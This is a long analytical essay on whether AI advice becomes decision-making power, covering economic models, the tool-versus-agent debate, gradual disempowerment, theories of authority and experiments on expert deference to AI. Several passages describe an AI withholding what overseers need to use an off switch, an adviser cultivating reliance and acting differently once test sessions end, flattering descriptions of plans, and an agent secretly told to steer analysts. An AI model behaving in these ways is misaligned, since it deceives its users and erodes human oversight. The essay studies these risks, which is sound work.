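A boss has a reason not to overrule a human adviser too often, because the more he expects to be overruled, the less he investigates. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser chooses his effort so that $g_A'(e) = (1-E)b$, where $b$ is what he gains from getting his own way and $g_A$ is his cost of effort. Firms should even overload their managers somewhat, because a busy boss interferes less. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) shows that this effect depends on whether the boss's knowledge makes the subordinate's work redundant. If she instead helps to weed out ideas that would have hurt them both, her involvement can motivate him. Their example is Apple's designers, who found Steve Jobs's constant interventions motivating even though he once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box.

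A credit-scoring model works just as well after an officer overrules it, so this argument for leaving the adviser alone doesn't apply. The organisation now has to worry about the person's effort instead. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt the model around that concern. An AI finds the organisation's best option with a fixed probability and without effort, while an employee chooses how hard to look. The organisation decides which of them has the final say. If the AI has it, the employee's findings matter only when the AI finds nothing, so the employee is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". An experiment with recruiters later tested this prediction about effort.

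For example, suppose an AI finds the best option 80% of the time. The employee's own favourite is worth 90% as much to the organisation as the best option, and the employee gets half as much from the AI's choice as from that favourite. With the quadratic cost again, the employee finds an answer 20% of the time if the AI has the final say and 60% of the time if the employee has it. The organisation gets 0.84 in the first case and 0.86 in the second, so it does better by giving the employee real power to decide. Without the AI it would get 0.90, because the employee would have nothing to fall back on and would always find an answer.

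Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may rationally choose a less reliable AI than it could have, or even an "antagonistic AI", which is biased towards options that the employee dislikes. But once the AI finds the best option with a probability of at least $\alpha$ (0.9 in the example), giving the AI the final say is always better for the organisation, however hard the employee would have worked. An organisation that keeps people in charge only to motivate them will therefore lose that reason as its AI improves.

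Formal authority may also matter less than it seems. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) compares an AI that controls a decision with one that can only advise the manager who makes it. The AI is right with probability $\nu_S$, the manager is right with probability $\nu_P$, and the manager follows the advice with probability $\rho$. Moving from advice to control raises the chance of a correct decision by $(1-\rho)(\nu_S-\nu_P)$. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the manager 60%, control adds 21 percentage points when $\rho = 0.3$ but only three when $\rho = 0.9$. In Gans's example of a global retailer, store managers readily adopt the AI's stocking plans because they can see that its forecasts work, so the AI needs little formal power there. By the same arithmetic, a well-trusted adviser loses little when formal power is withheld from it.

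The revised version of the paper adds that transparent AI can guide through influence where opaque AI would need control. So if an organisation adds explanations to help people check the advice, people may also follow it more. But Gans treats this as a thought experiment and assumes a value for $\rho$ instead of modelling whether the manager checks the advice.

An adviser can also affect how much the reviewer knows. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate withholds information that would make checking easier unless he gains more from a well-informed boss than from getting his own way with an uninformed one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) extends the point to AI, suggesting that a system with an off switch might have a reason to withhold the information a person needs to use the switch well. This applies only to a system that pursues its own goals and takes the reviewer's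 knowledge into account, and a loan-scoring model does neither.

People with AI advisers already have such motives. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) models a chief executive who finds a possible deal and must assess it. The board can help, but asking for help suggests weakness and raises the risk of dismissal. A private and nearly free AI adviser lets the chief executive ask less often, so the board learns less. Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board, which recovers some of the lost information but leaves weaker chief executives in place. The board loses real authority even though the AI never advises it and nobody has changed its powers.

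Giving the directors AI too only partly offsets this, unless it improves their skills much more than the chief executive's. In Ferreira and Li's model, AI lowers the firm's value through its ability to solve problems on its own but raises it by making the chief executive more skilled, so they don't conclude that AI in the executive suite is bad overall.

Finally, the reviewer's cost of checking may not stay fixed. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), people build skill by dealing with the AI's failures and lose it when they let the AI handle cases. To keep their skill from declining, they must actively work on at least a share

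$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi+\gamma}$$

of cases, where $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ is how much a failure teaches and $\gamma$ is how fast unused skill decays. If $\varphi$ is ten times $\gamma$, the share is half of all cases at a 10% failure rate and 91% at a 1% failure rate. Checking correct outputs may teach something too, which lowers the required share, but it still rises as the AI improves unless a correct output teaches as much as a failure. A loan officer who sensibly checks less this year may therefore find each check harder next year. In Aghion and Tirole's terms her $c$ goes up, and she has reason to check less again.

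## Arguments over whether better advice will, or should, become the power to decide

In the economists' models, an organisation chooses who has the final say, and the reviewer then uses that right well or badly. People worried about very powerful AI have long disputed the earlier question of whether anyone will keep leaving the final say to a person once the adviser is clearly better.

### Tool AI and the case against it

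In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute, a small research group that expected advanced AI to pursue its own goals. He thought the group had overlooked a safer design, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

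In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. A tool then displays that action with its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky expected that they could build even extremely capable AI as a tool, and he thought this should be the default picture of the future.

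He also described how a tool might gain some independence. If it needed more data, people could review its proposals for collecting it, then skip particular review steps once those steps were clearly working as intended. This is a sensible way to run a process, but it can also turn a tool into an agent without anyone choosing to build one, because every review that never finds a problem becomes a candidate for removal.

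Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research group, wrote a reply. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a look back from 2023, reduces it to two main points: tool AI is hard to build, and it isn't the obvious way to build AI. "Show the user a plan" sounds simple, but a program that selects explanations needs some measure of a good one. If the measure is the user's reaction, the program will search for whatever produces that reaction. Accuracy alone won't do either, because a fully accurate account of why a chess computer moved a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. And if a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm the claim by reading the sequence. (A laboratory could at least make the protein and test it. A loan officer has nothing like that before she signs.)

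Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places its orders without suggesting anything to a person, because seeking approval would be more trouble than it is worth.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, generalised this observation about cost into a prediction. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, no improvement to the rest can make it more than $1/h$ times as fast. If human approval causes half the delay in a trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. At the Chinese lender, if the model's analysis took one minute and the officer's meeting half an hour, making the analysis instantaneous would shorten the process by 3%, while dropping the meeting would shorten it by 97%. As the AI gets faster, removing the person accounts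 for a larger share of the time that can still be saved.

Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later players, many of them not grandmasters, mostly picked among the computer's suggestions but still contributed a lot. From around 2007, players increasingly lost through their own mistakes, including misclicks, and their role shrank largely to preparing openings. But chess suits the argument unusually well, because everyone agrees on who won, the result comes within hours, and nobody has a right to hear the reasons for a move. A lender gets much slower and patchier feedback, so it may not notice when its officers are doing good or when they start to do more harm than good.

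Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own data and calculations learns faster. As a simple example, suppose a system has to find the income above which borrowers repay. With randomly chosen borrowers, it needs roughly 1,000 examples to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth of the range. If it can choose each borrower, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs about ten.

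But this second advantage has little to do with authority. A system that chooses which documents to request and which calculations to run can still leave the loan decision to the officer. Faster learning gives organisations a reason to let AI run the investigation, but only speed and cost give them a reason to let it make the decision. Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow or stop the move to letting AI decide, though the pressure to do so will remain.

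By late 2026 the prediction that agents would spread has come true. AI companies sell systems that carry out long tasks with tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that users want such systems and that building them makes business sense. A commenter on the 2023 look back judged that Gwern was winning, but credited Karnofsky with something like a forecast of generative AI. Karnofsky was also right that the two steps are separable, which made agents easier to build. A little surrounding software determines whether the same language model suggests a command or runs it, and the default in coding agents has been moving from asking for permission towards acting without it.

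The record on authority is more mixed. An agent can edit files for hours without gaining the right to release the product. The Chinese lender moved in the opposite direction when it brought its officers back for commercial reasons, which no one would expect from the argument from speed.

### When the best advice is to keep following the advice

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* gives a different reason to doubt that AI tools will remain tools. Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so for many goals the best plan is to have the AI pursue the goal directly. This doesn't have to be explicit in the plan, which could instead lead people to consult the system often and always do what it recommends.

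A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would have no reason to set up a lasting agent. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" restricts only the suggesting, and the plan can still include such an agent.

None of this applies to a loan-scoring model, which can output only approvals, amounts, rates and terms. But if a bank asks a general-purpose model how to shorten its approval times, "approve the clear cases automatically" is an obvious answer. It may also be good advice, and a human consultant would probably give it too. So a model with no hidden motive can still recommend that it be given the power to decide those cases, and the bank has to judge the proposal on its merits.

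Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models the quieter version, in which the adviser gains control through habit. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. Then

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how much a message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. Take $\eta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$. A person who starts out ignoring the advice will follow it about half the time after 15 rounds, and about 83% of the time in the long run. If the messages stop building reliance at the halfway point, it takes another 69 rounds for the figure to fall to a quarter.

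An adviser that earns a reward for approval in each round gains from building reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough to make up for the effort. In Oberman's worked example, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, with the same reward. A company could test such a system in short sessions, find nothing wrong, and then deploy it in sessions long enough that its best strategy is to build reliance. Screening individual messages wouldn't necessarily help, because an adviser can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway.

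Some safeguards work in the model. A fixed cap on the adviser's influence limits how much control the person can lose, and frequent enough memory resets remove the incentive to build reliance, but neither recovers what the person has already lost. The model is deliberately crude and leaves out, for example, people who use a recommendation to think of a third option, as a good loan officer might when she sees a rate that looks too high.

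In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes scoring advice on how well it would work if the client accepted it, to remove the adviser's incentive to describe its plans flatteringly. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the client adopts it and nothing otherwise. An honest description persuades 60% of clients and a flattering one persuades 90%. An adviser scored on actual results can expect a score of 6 with the honest description and 9 with the flattering one. An adviser scored on the plan's value if adopted gets 10 either way, so it gains nothing by flattering.

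It gains nothing by being honest either, so the developer has to reward accuracy separately. Learning such a score from records is also difficult in practice. A lender that trained its system on repayment among approved loans might reward it for discouraging officers from lending to difficult applicants, since the score leaves out applicants who never get a loan. Drexler worries more that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be the most appealing ones, whether or not their advice is good.

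### Dividing the adviser into parts

Drexler argues more broadly that very capable AI need not be a single agent. In his services model, people develop many systems for limited tasks and combine them as needed. He expects competition to push people to give AI "tactical" decisions, such as those in guiding missiles or trading shares, because faster decisions have the advantage there. He doesn't expect the same for strategic decisions, because a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options to people. A strategy can even include very fast responses that people approved in advance, as American nuclear strategy has for decades. Senior people therefore lose little by keeping their authority, and they take a growing risk by surrendering it unless they are highly confident in the system.

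Drexler also argues that consulting people is part of the job in design work, because much of the task is finding out what they want. This is his answer to the claim that people only slow things down.

Drexler's account of strategy has a weak point. Under time pressure, he writes, a leader could scan a list of presumably excellent options and choose by gut feeling. She would hold the formal authority, but most of the real authority would lie in drawing up the list. His argument also protects only the people at the top. A decision on a single loan is much closer to tactics than to strategy, so a bank could fit his picture perfectly even if its loan officers no longer decided anything, as long as its directors still set lending policy.

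In a later essay, Drexler described an "open agency model" for large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. Some AI models propose plans, while others criticise them and help people choose. Separate agents carry out limited steps within budgets and schedules, and independent monitors provide feedback for revising the plan. For the couple with the severance payment, one model would propose terms and another would look for facts not reflected in the rating. The officer would consider both and choose, and a program authorised to make only that payment would pay out the loan.

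She would then have an objection to read along with the recommendation, which the bank's traffic light does not give her. But Drexler says explicitly that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so one large AI model could play every part. The critic might then miss whatever the proposer missed. Drexler argues that deceptive collusion between AI systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. He may be right, but two models can agree on a wrong answer without colluding. For example, both would miss the severance payment if the form left it out.

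Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build AI systems without agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions, with explicit uncertainty, but is not trained to act in the world or please people. They suggest using it to speed up research and as a guardrail on AI agents.

As a research aid, Scientist AI would only advise. Its role as a guardrail is less clear-cut. Suppose it estimates the probability that an agent's next action will cause serious harm, and software blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The block is binding, even though the system producing the estimate has no goals. Whoever sets the threshold has decided a class of cases in advance.

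Oberman's result helps explain why Bengio and colleagues care about what goes on inside the adviser. (Oberman is affiliated with LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI.) Restricting a system to giving advice does not remove its incentive to cultivate reliance if training rewards it for approval. A Scientist AI that worked as intended would lack that incentive. But its users might still stop checking it, for the reasons in Aghion and Tirole's model.

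### Competition between organisations

Making AI advisers safer doesn't determine how organisations will use them. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing it. These institutions respond to people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't run without human work. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Competition then pushes each organisation to hand over more to AI, although none wants the overall result.

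A simple game shows how this could happen. Two lenders each earn 10 while both have officers review loans. If one drops the reviews, it earns 12 and its rival earns 7. If both drop them, errors spread, borrowers lose trust, and each lender earns 8. Each lender earns more by dropping the reviews whatever its rival does, so both drop them and end up earning less than when they started.

The fullest reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes that accept much of the mechanism but doubt the conclusion. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with each other repeatedly. Repeated dealings matter in the game above because, if each lender expects the other to respond to a defection by dropping reviews permanently, both should keep reviews as long as next year's profit counts at least half as much as this year's. Governments can also regulate, and leaders whose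 AI advisers told them truthfully that they were about to lose control would have strong reason to stop. The notes conclude that if AI reliably does what its users intend, ordinary people might lose influence to owners and officials, who would keep theirs. Their rough guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite such AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

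This argument is persuasive about the few people who run the leading AI companies and countries, but less so about lenders, hospitals and recruiters, because there are thousands of them and each can change its procedures without the others noticing. The notes' own best version of the opposing case involves about 20 AI developers, hundreds of firms selling products built on their models, and customers who come to prefer AI that plays down the long-term risks. Truthful advice also goes to whoever deploys the adviser. A bank's system might correctly advise the board that dropping reviews would raise profits, and the couple who need a review would have no say in the board's decision.

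*The Veto Variable* (2026) claims that the same outcome can occur without competition. A single AI system built to promote human welfare could rationally leave people with nominal authority but no influence, because its welfare measure may only slightly penalise capturing their ability to object.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain feedback loops that make things worse but none that counteract them. Societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against technologies and redirected them. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of an invention to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. A widespread belief that AI is about to take control could also provoke resistance before it does, just as a bank fails when enough customers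 expect it to and withdraw their money.

Jedlička suggests that a smooth slide from advising to deciding is unlikely, but the historical analogies don't show how strong the resistance would be or whether it would come in time. Opponents may also have no obvious moment to protest. A law that transferred lending decisions to a machine would attract attention, but if loan officers merely stop disagreeing with the machine, their job descriptions stay the same.

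Slow change at least leaves time to respond, provided people can still take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. By that standard the Chinese lender was never disempowered, because it could bring its officers back. A lender that waited 20 years might find nobody left who knew how to interview a borrower. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

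How long institutions could protect people depends on the threat. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers an AI that has its own uses for the resources humans need. Rules that guarantee people a share of those resources last only while the value of the AI's dependence on people, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds that share. If people need 20 units, the rules hold when dependence is worth 15 and the AI would lose 10 in a conflict. They fail once dependence drops to 5. A stronger enforcer doesn't remove the problem, because people then have to trust the enforcer. The result has little bearing on a bank's rating system, which has no use for the couple's money, but it suggests that formal rights alone can't protect people from a much more capable agent.

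### Whether the better judge should decide

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether handing over decisions would be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and if an AI system were reliably wiser and better motivated, keeping it out of power could be a grave mistake. Political philosophers have long debated the same question about human experts.

Suppose an official decides benefit claims and gets 85% of them right. An AI adviser gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. On yes-or-no claims, they will disagree 18.5% of the time, and the adviser will be right in 77% of those disagreements.

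David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. He denies that this gives them a right to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. In his view, political power needs a justification that all qualified points of view can accept, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. So the adviser's 95% does not give it the right to decide. The official has her position because a lawful procedure gave it to her, not because she is the best judge.

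Estlund's requirement is hardest to meet where people dispute the standard of success. There is a right answer to whether a claimant worked the required number of weeks, and records can usually settle it. There may be no right answer to which of two families more deserves a council flat, and a system that gets 95% of such cases "right" has only matched somebody's answers. Under this argument, a legislature could delegate decisions to a machine, as it now delegates them to agencies, and the machine's accuracy would be a good reason to do so. The machine's authority would still come from the delegation, which the legislature could withdraw.

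Joseph Raz's account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is more favourable to the adviser. Raz holds that one party normally has authority over a person if she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. The official already has reason to decide each claim correctly under the law, and she will do so in 95% of cases if she follows the adviser and 85% if she relies on her own judgement.

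Raz adds that an authoritative directive should replace the person's own weighing of those reasons, not be added to it as one more consideration. If the official settles every disagreement in her own favour, she is back at 85%, and if she settles a random half of them that way, she gets 90%. The arithmetic therefore supports Raz, because partial deference is worse than full deference unless she can tell which disagreements she is right about.

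Taken that far, Raz's argument seems to make approval without independent judgement a duty. But he allows an exception by distinguishing clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the sum is clearly wrong, even if only by a little. An error of thousands may go unnoticed until someone adds the numbers again. Rejecting a clear mistake doesn't require redoing the work, so it doesn't defeat the purpose of having an authority. An official who notices that a form left out a severance payment has found a clear mistake. If half of the adviser's errors are clear and she corrects only those, accuracy rises to 97.5%, which neither of them could reach alone.

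Authority in Raz's sense also varies by person and subject. In his example, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. An AI adviser might likewise have authority over a trainee but not a veteran, or over ordinary pension claims but not unusual ones. No one can tell from an average accuracy of 95% where those boundaries lie, and a rule requiring every official to follow every recommendation would apply regardless of them. Such a rule would also come from the agency, not the machine. At the German bank, front-desk staff who respect a red light are obeying the managers who told them to.

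In later work Raz added that on some matters it is better to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. This is a far stronger reason to let people choose their own careers than to let an official rule on a claimant's income. The official has no personal stake in deciding that could outweigh the claimant's interest in a right answer. An agency that wants to keep the official in that role therefore needs another justification, such as catching clear mistakes or giving claimants someone who can hear an appeal and reverse the result.

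Estlund and Raz can both be right about the benefits office. The official may have good reason to defer to the adviser on most claims, even though the adviser has no right to bind the claimants. She would then follow its advice nearly all the time and remain answerable for the outcome, which is roughly the arrangement many organisations say they have.

Oberman's model measures a person's power by what she could still secure if the adviser sent the worst possible messages. The idea comes from Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree when someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. An adviser's good track record doesn't show what would happen if the advice became bad. Two officials might both accept 97.5% of the same system's recommendations, but after a faulty update, one would notice the change and stop following the system, while the other would go on approving its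 recommendations.

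## Controlled experiments on people who receive AI advice

Those two officials are indistinguishable while the advice stays good. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing the advice and checking whether their decisions change with it. Experimenters can also plant errors, shorten the time available or swap a good adviser for a worse one to study the pressures on a reviewer one at a time.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

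*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The AI company Anthropic ran the trial on its own coding agent, Claude Code, and introduced it in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that separates what a programme caused from what happened alongside it.

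Each analyst worked for about an hour on data from an invented farming cooperative. Some of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. The board would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but hadn't said how to measure productivity. The analysts had to choose a measure and settle three other questions of method before making a recommendation. 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a detailed Chinese news report on the trial, gives the agreement for each choice.

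| Choice | Two defensible options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

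A coin flip decided which side the agent would favour on each choice, and another decided which side it would favour in the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to raise its view when the analysis reached each decision and to make the strongest honest case for it. It could not invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its view. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*.

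Most experiments on AI advice use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice. That isn't possible here because "yield per hectare" can't be marked right or wrong, and an analyst who agrees with the agent may be deferring to it or may already share its view. Coin flips alone determined which analysts had an agent that favoured yield per hectare, so the two groups should have had similar views on average beforehand. Any large difference between their choices therefore came from the agent.

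Herdağdelen and colleagues call this difference the flip rate. If A is one of the two options,

$$F = P(\text{A chosen} \mid \text{agent favours A}) - P(\text{A chosen} \mid \text{agent favours B}).$$

Across the four choices, the flip rate $F$ was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83. When a fair coin picks the agent's side, the share of choices that match that side is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{F}{2}$. This gives the trial's headline figure of 86%, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The flip rate is the better measure of deference. If no one opposed the agent out of contrariness, the coin determined 72% of the choices and the analysts decided the other 28% themselves, with half of those matching the agent's side by chance.

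Forming a view in advance only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. In 38 cases, an analyst took a side before the agent gave its view. When the agent disagreed, 60% switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. The registered effect was 53 points before rounding. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent built the model, then argued for a different option on two of the choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

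Such cases were rare. On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure or proposal offered and adjust it too little.

### The recommendation, and the reasons people gave for it

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was weaker. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it opposed the extension. The estimated effect was 17 points, which is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069). With about 25 analysts on each side, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a gap of roughly 40 points or more. The trial also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate.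 That effect was 23 points and also not significant (p = 0.110).

The agent could still affect the recommendation through earlier choices, even though its direct effect was small. Each methodological choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4%. Once the analysts had an estimate, they had little left to decide. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. In the terms of *Defining AI-Native Systems*, the earlier choices dominated the later one because they fixed the information available for it. If the board had protected only the final recommendation from AI influence, most of that influence would have remained.

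Afterwards, without access to their conversations with the agent, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over its alternative. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When rating the recommendation, 52% considered it more their own than the agent's. Average confidence in the conclusions was 71 out of 100 among analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices and 73 among those who had resisted at least once.

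These answers don't prove that the analysts were unaware of the influence. Someone asked why yield per hectare is the better measure will give reasons for it, not explain where those reasons came from. An analyst may also have found an argument convincing and adopted it, as people do with arguments from colleagues. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a board would read a confident explanation in the analyst's own name and have no way to see that the position it defended had been picked by a coin flip.

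People misjudged what influenced their decisions long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. They relied on those prices as heavily as students did, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. Turner (2026) concludes from this in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A bank would have the same problem if it asked its loan officers whether they thought for themselves.

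### How much weight the trial can bear

The main effect is too large to attribute to the sample size, since even the lower end of its interval is 60 points. The timing of the registration is a more reasonable concern. Researchers register an analysis plan in advance so that they can't choose the calculations that give the most striking result, and this team registered its plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But a 72-point gap between randomly assigned groups doesn't depend on subtle analytical choices. The results on switching sides and on the final recommendation come from fewer observations and deserve more caution.

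The trial's most important limitation is that its agent was told to take a side and defend it, which ordinary coding agents are not. The agent also seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The trial therefore measured what an agent can do when it argues for one option, not what agents typically do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how effective AI can be in that role. In four experiments covering 18,978 conversations, AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. Most of the advantage seems to have come from how much information the systems could produce quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

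Agents without such orders still favour some options over others. In a check without assigned sides, Anthropic's agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that its AI analyst reported effects on individuals every time it worked in the programming language R, but effects on the whole population when it worked in Python. Neither approach is wrong, but Nesta traced the difference to the most popular software library in each language rather than to the research question. Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, ran two coding agents repeatedly on a social science study. Under default settings, Claude Code fitted about 55 statistical models per run on average, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, about 18. Someone who picks a coding agent, or even a programming language, may be choosing a method without realising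 it.

An agent's consistent defaults matter most when many people use it. Suppose 20 teams would split evenly on how to measure productivity if they worked alone. If they all used an agent with the same preference, and it influenced them as strongly as the agent in the trial did, about 17 would choose the same measure. Readers might take this agreement as strong evidence, although most of it would come from the agent. None of these choices would be a mistake that checking could find, unlike a shared flaw in a bank's scoring system.

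Following the agent may also have been sensible. Both options were defensible, so an analyst had little to gain from another half hour of choosing between them, much like the reviewer in Aghion and Tirole's model whose adviser wants nearly what she wants. The board lost out, because it would want to know if two reasonable methods led to opposite recommendations, and an analyst who never considered the second method can't tell it.

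The participants were experienced in the method but new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of work experience in analysis. An agronomist who had spent years with such cooperatives might have resisted the agent's influence more. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce that influence, although a trial of 50 people could have missed small or moderate differences.

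Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who had the agent. Reviewers who didn't know which analyses involved AI found serious flaws in six of the 11 analyses without it (55%) and in three of the 50 with it (6%). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 11 reportedly chose to work without the agent, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits, which only random assignment could rule out. At face value, the comparison suggests the agent made the work faster and more competent while taking over most of the choices in it.

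An agent whose analyses contain fewer serious flaws can still repeat the same flaw in every run. Nesta's human analysts had concluded that a dataset violated the core assumptions behind difference-in-differences, the method that compares changes over time. None of the agent's runs on the same data reached that conclusion. An organisation that removed its human analysts because the agent made fewer coding errors would have lost the people who noticed that the method didn't apply.

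### Changing the clock, the adviser or the answer

The task in the analysts' trial had no right answer, so the trial couldn't show whether deference led to errors. Other experiments use questions that have one, so researchers can test whether a particular pressure causes people to miss errors.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their overall performance, but the experiment also found an automation bias rate of 7%, counting cases in which wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them worse, because experts in a hurry moved further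 towards the wrong figure. With 28 participants, this is weak evidence for either result, and it doesn't support the common claim that reviewers in a hurry approve whatever they are given. The experts had also made their own estimates before seeing the advice, which a loan officer with a long queue may never do.

The quality of the adviser can matter more than timing. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) took its title and prediction from the model by Athey and colleagues. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications with AI recommendations whose quality was randomly varied. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each application and more often took the recommended candidate. Recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. More experienced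 recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

This is good evidence that a better adviser can reduce people's effort enough to cancel out its advantage, as the model predicts can happen, depending on how hard the advice is to check. The experiment doesn't show that worse AI is generally preferable, and it predates today's language models.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested error-catching more directly, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations that half of them received for three of the cases. Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment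 the difference was 14 points. If the errors did no harm on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

This result is more worrying because all of the physicians had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they were not required to use the recommendations. The training may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The physicians scored 73% with half the recommendations corrupted, so they must have rejected or repaired a good deal of bad advice.

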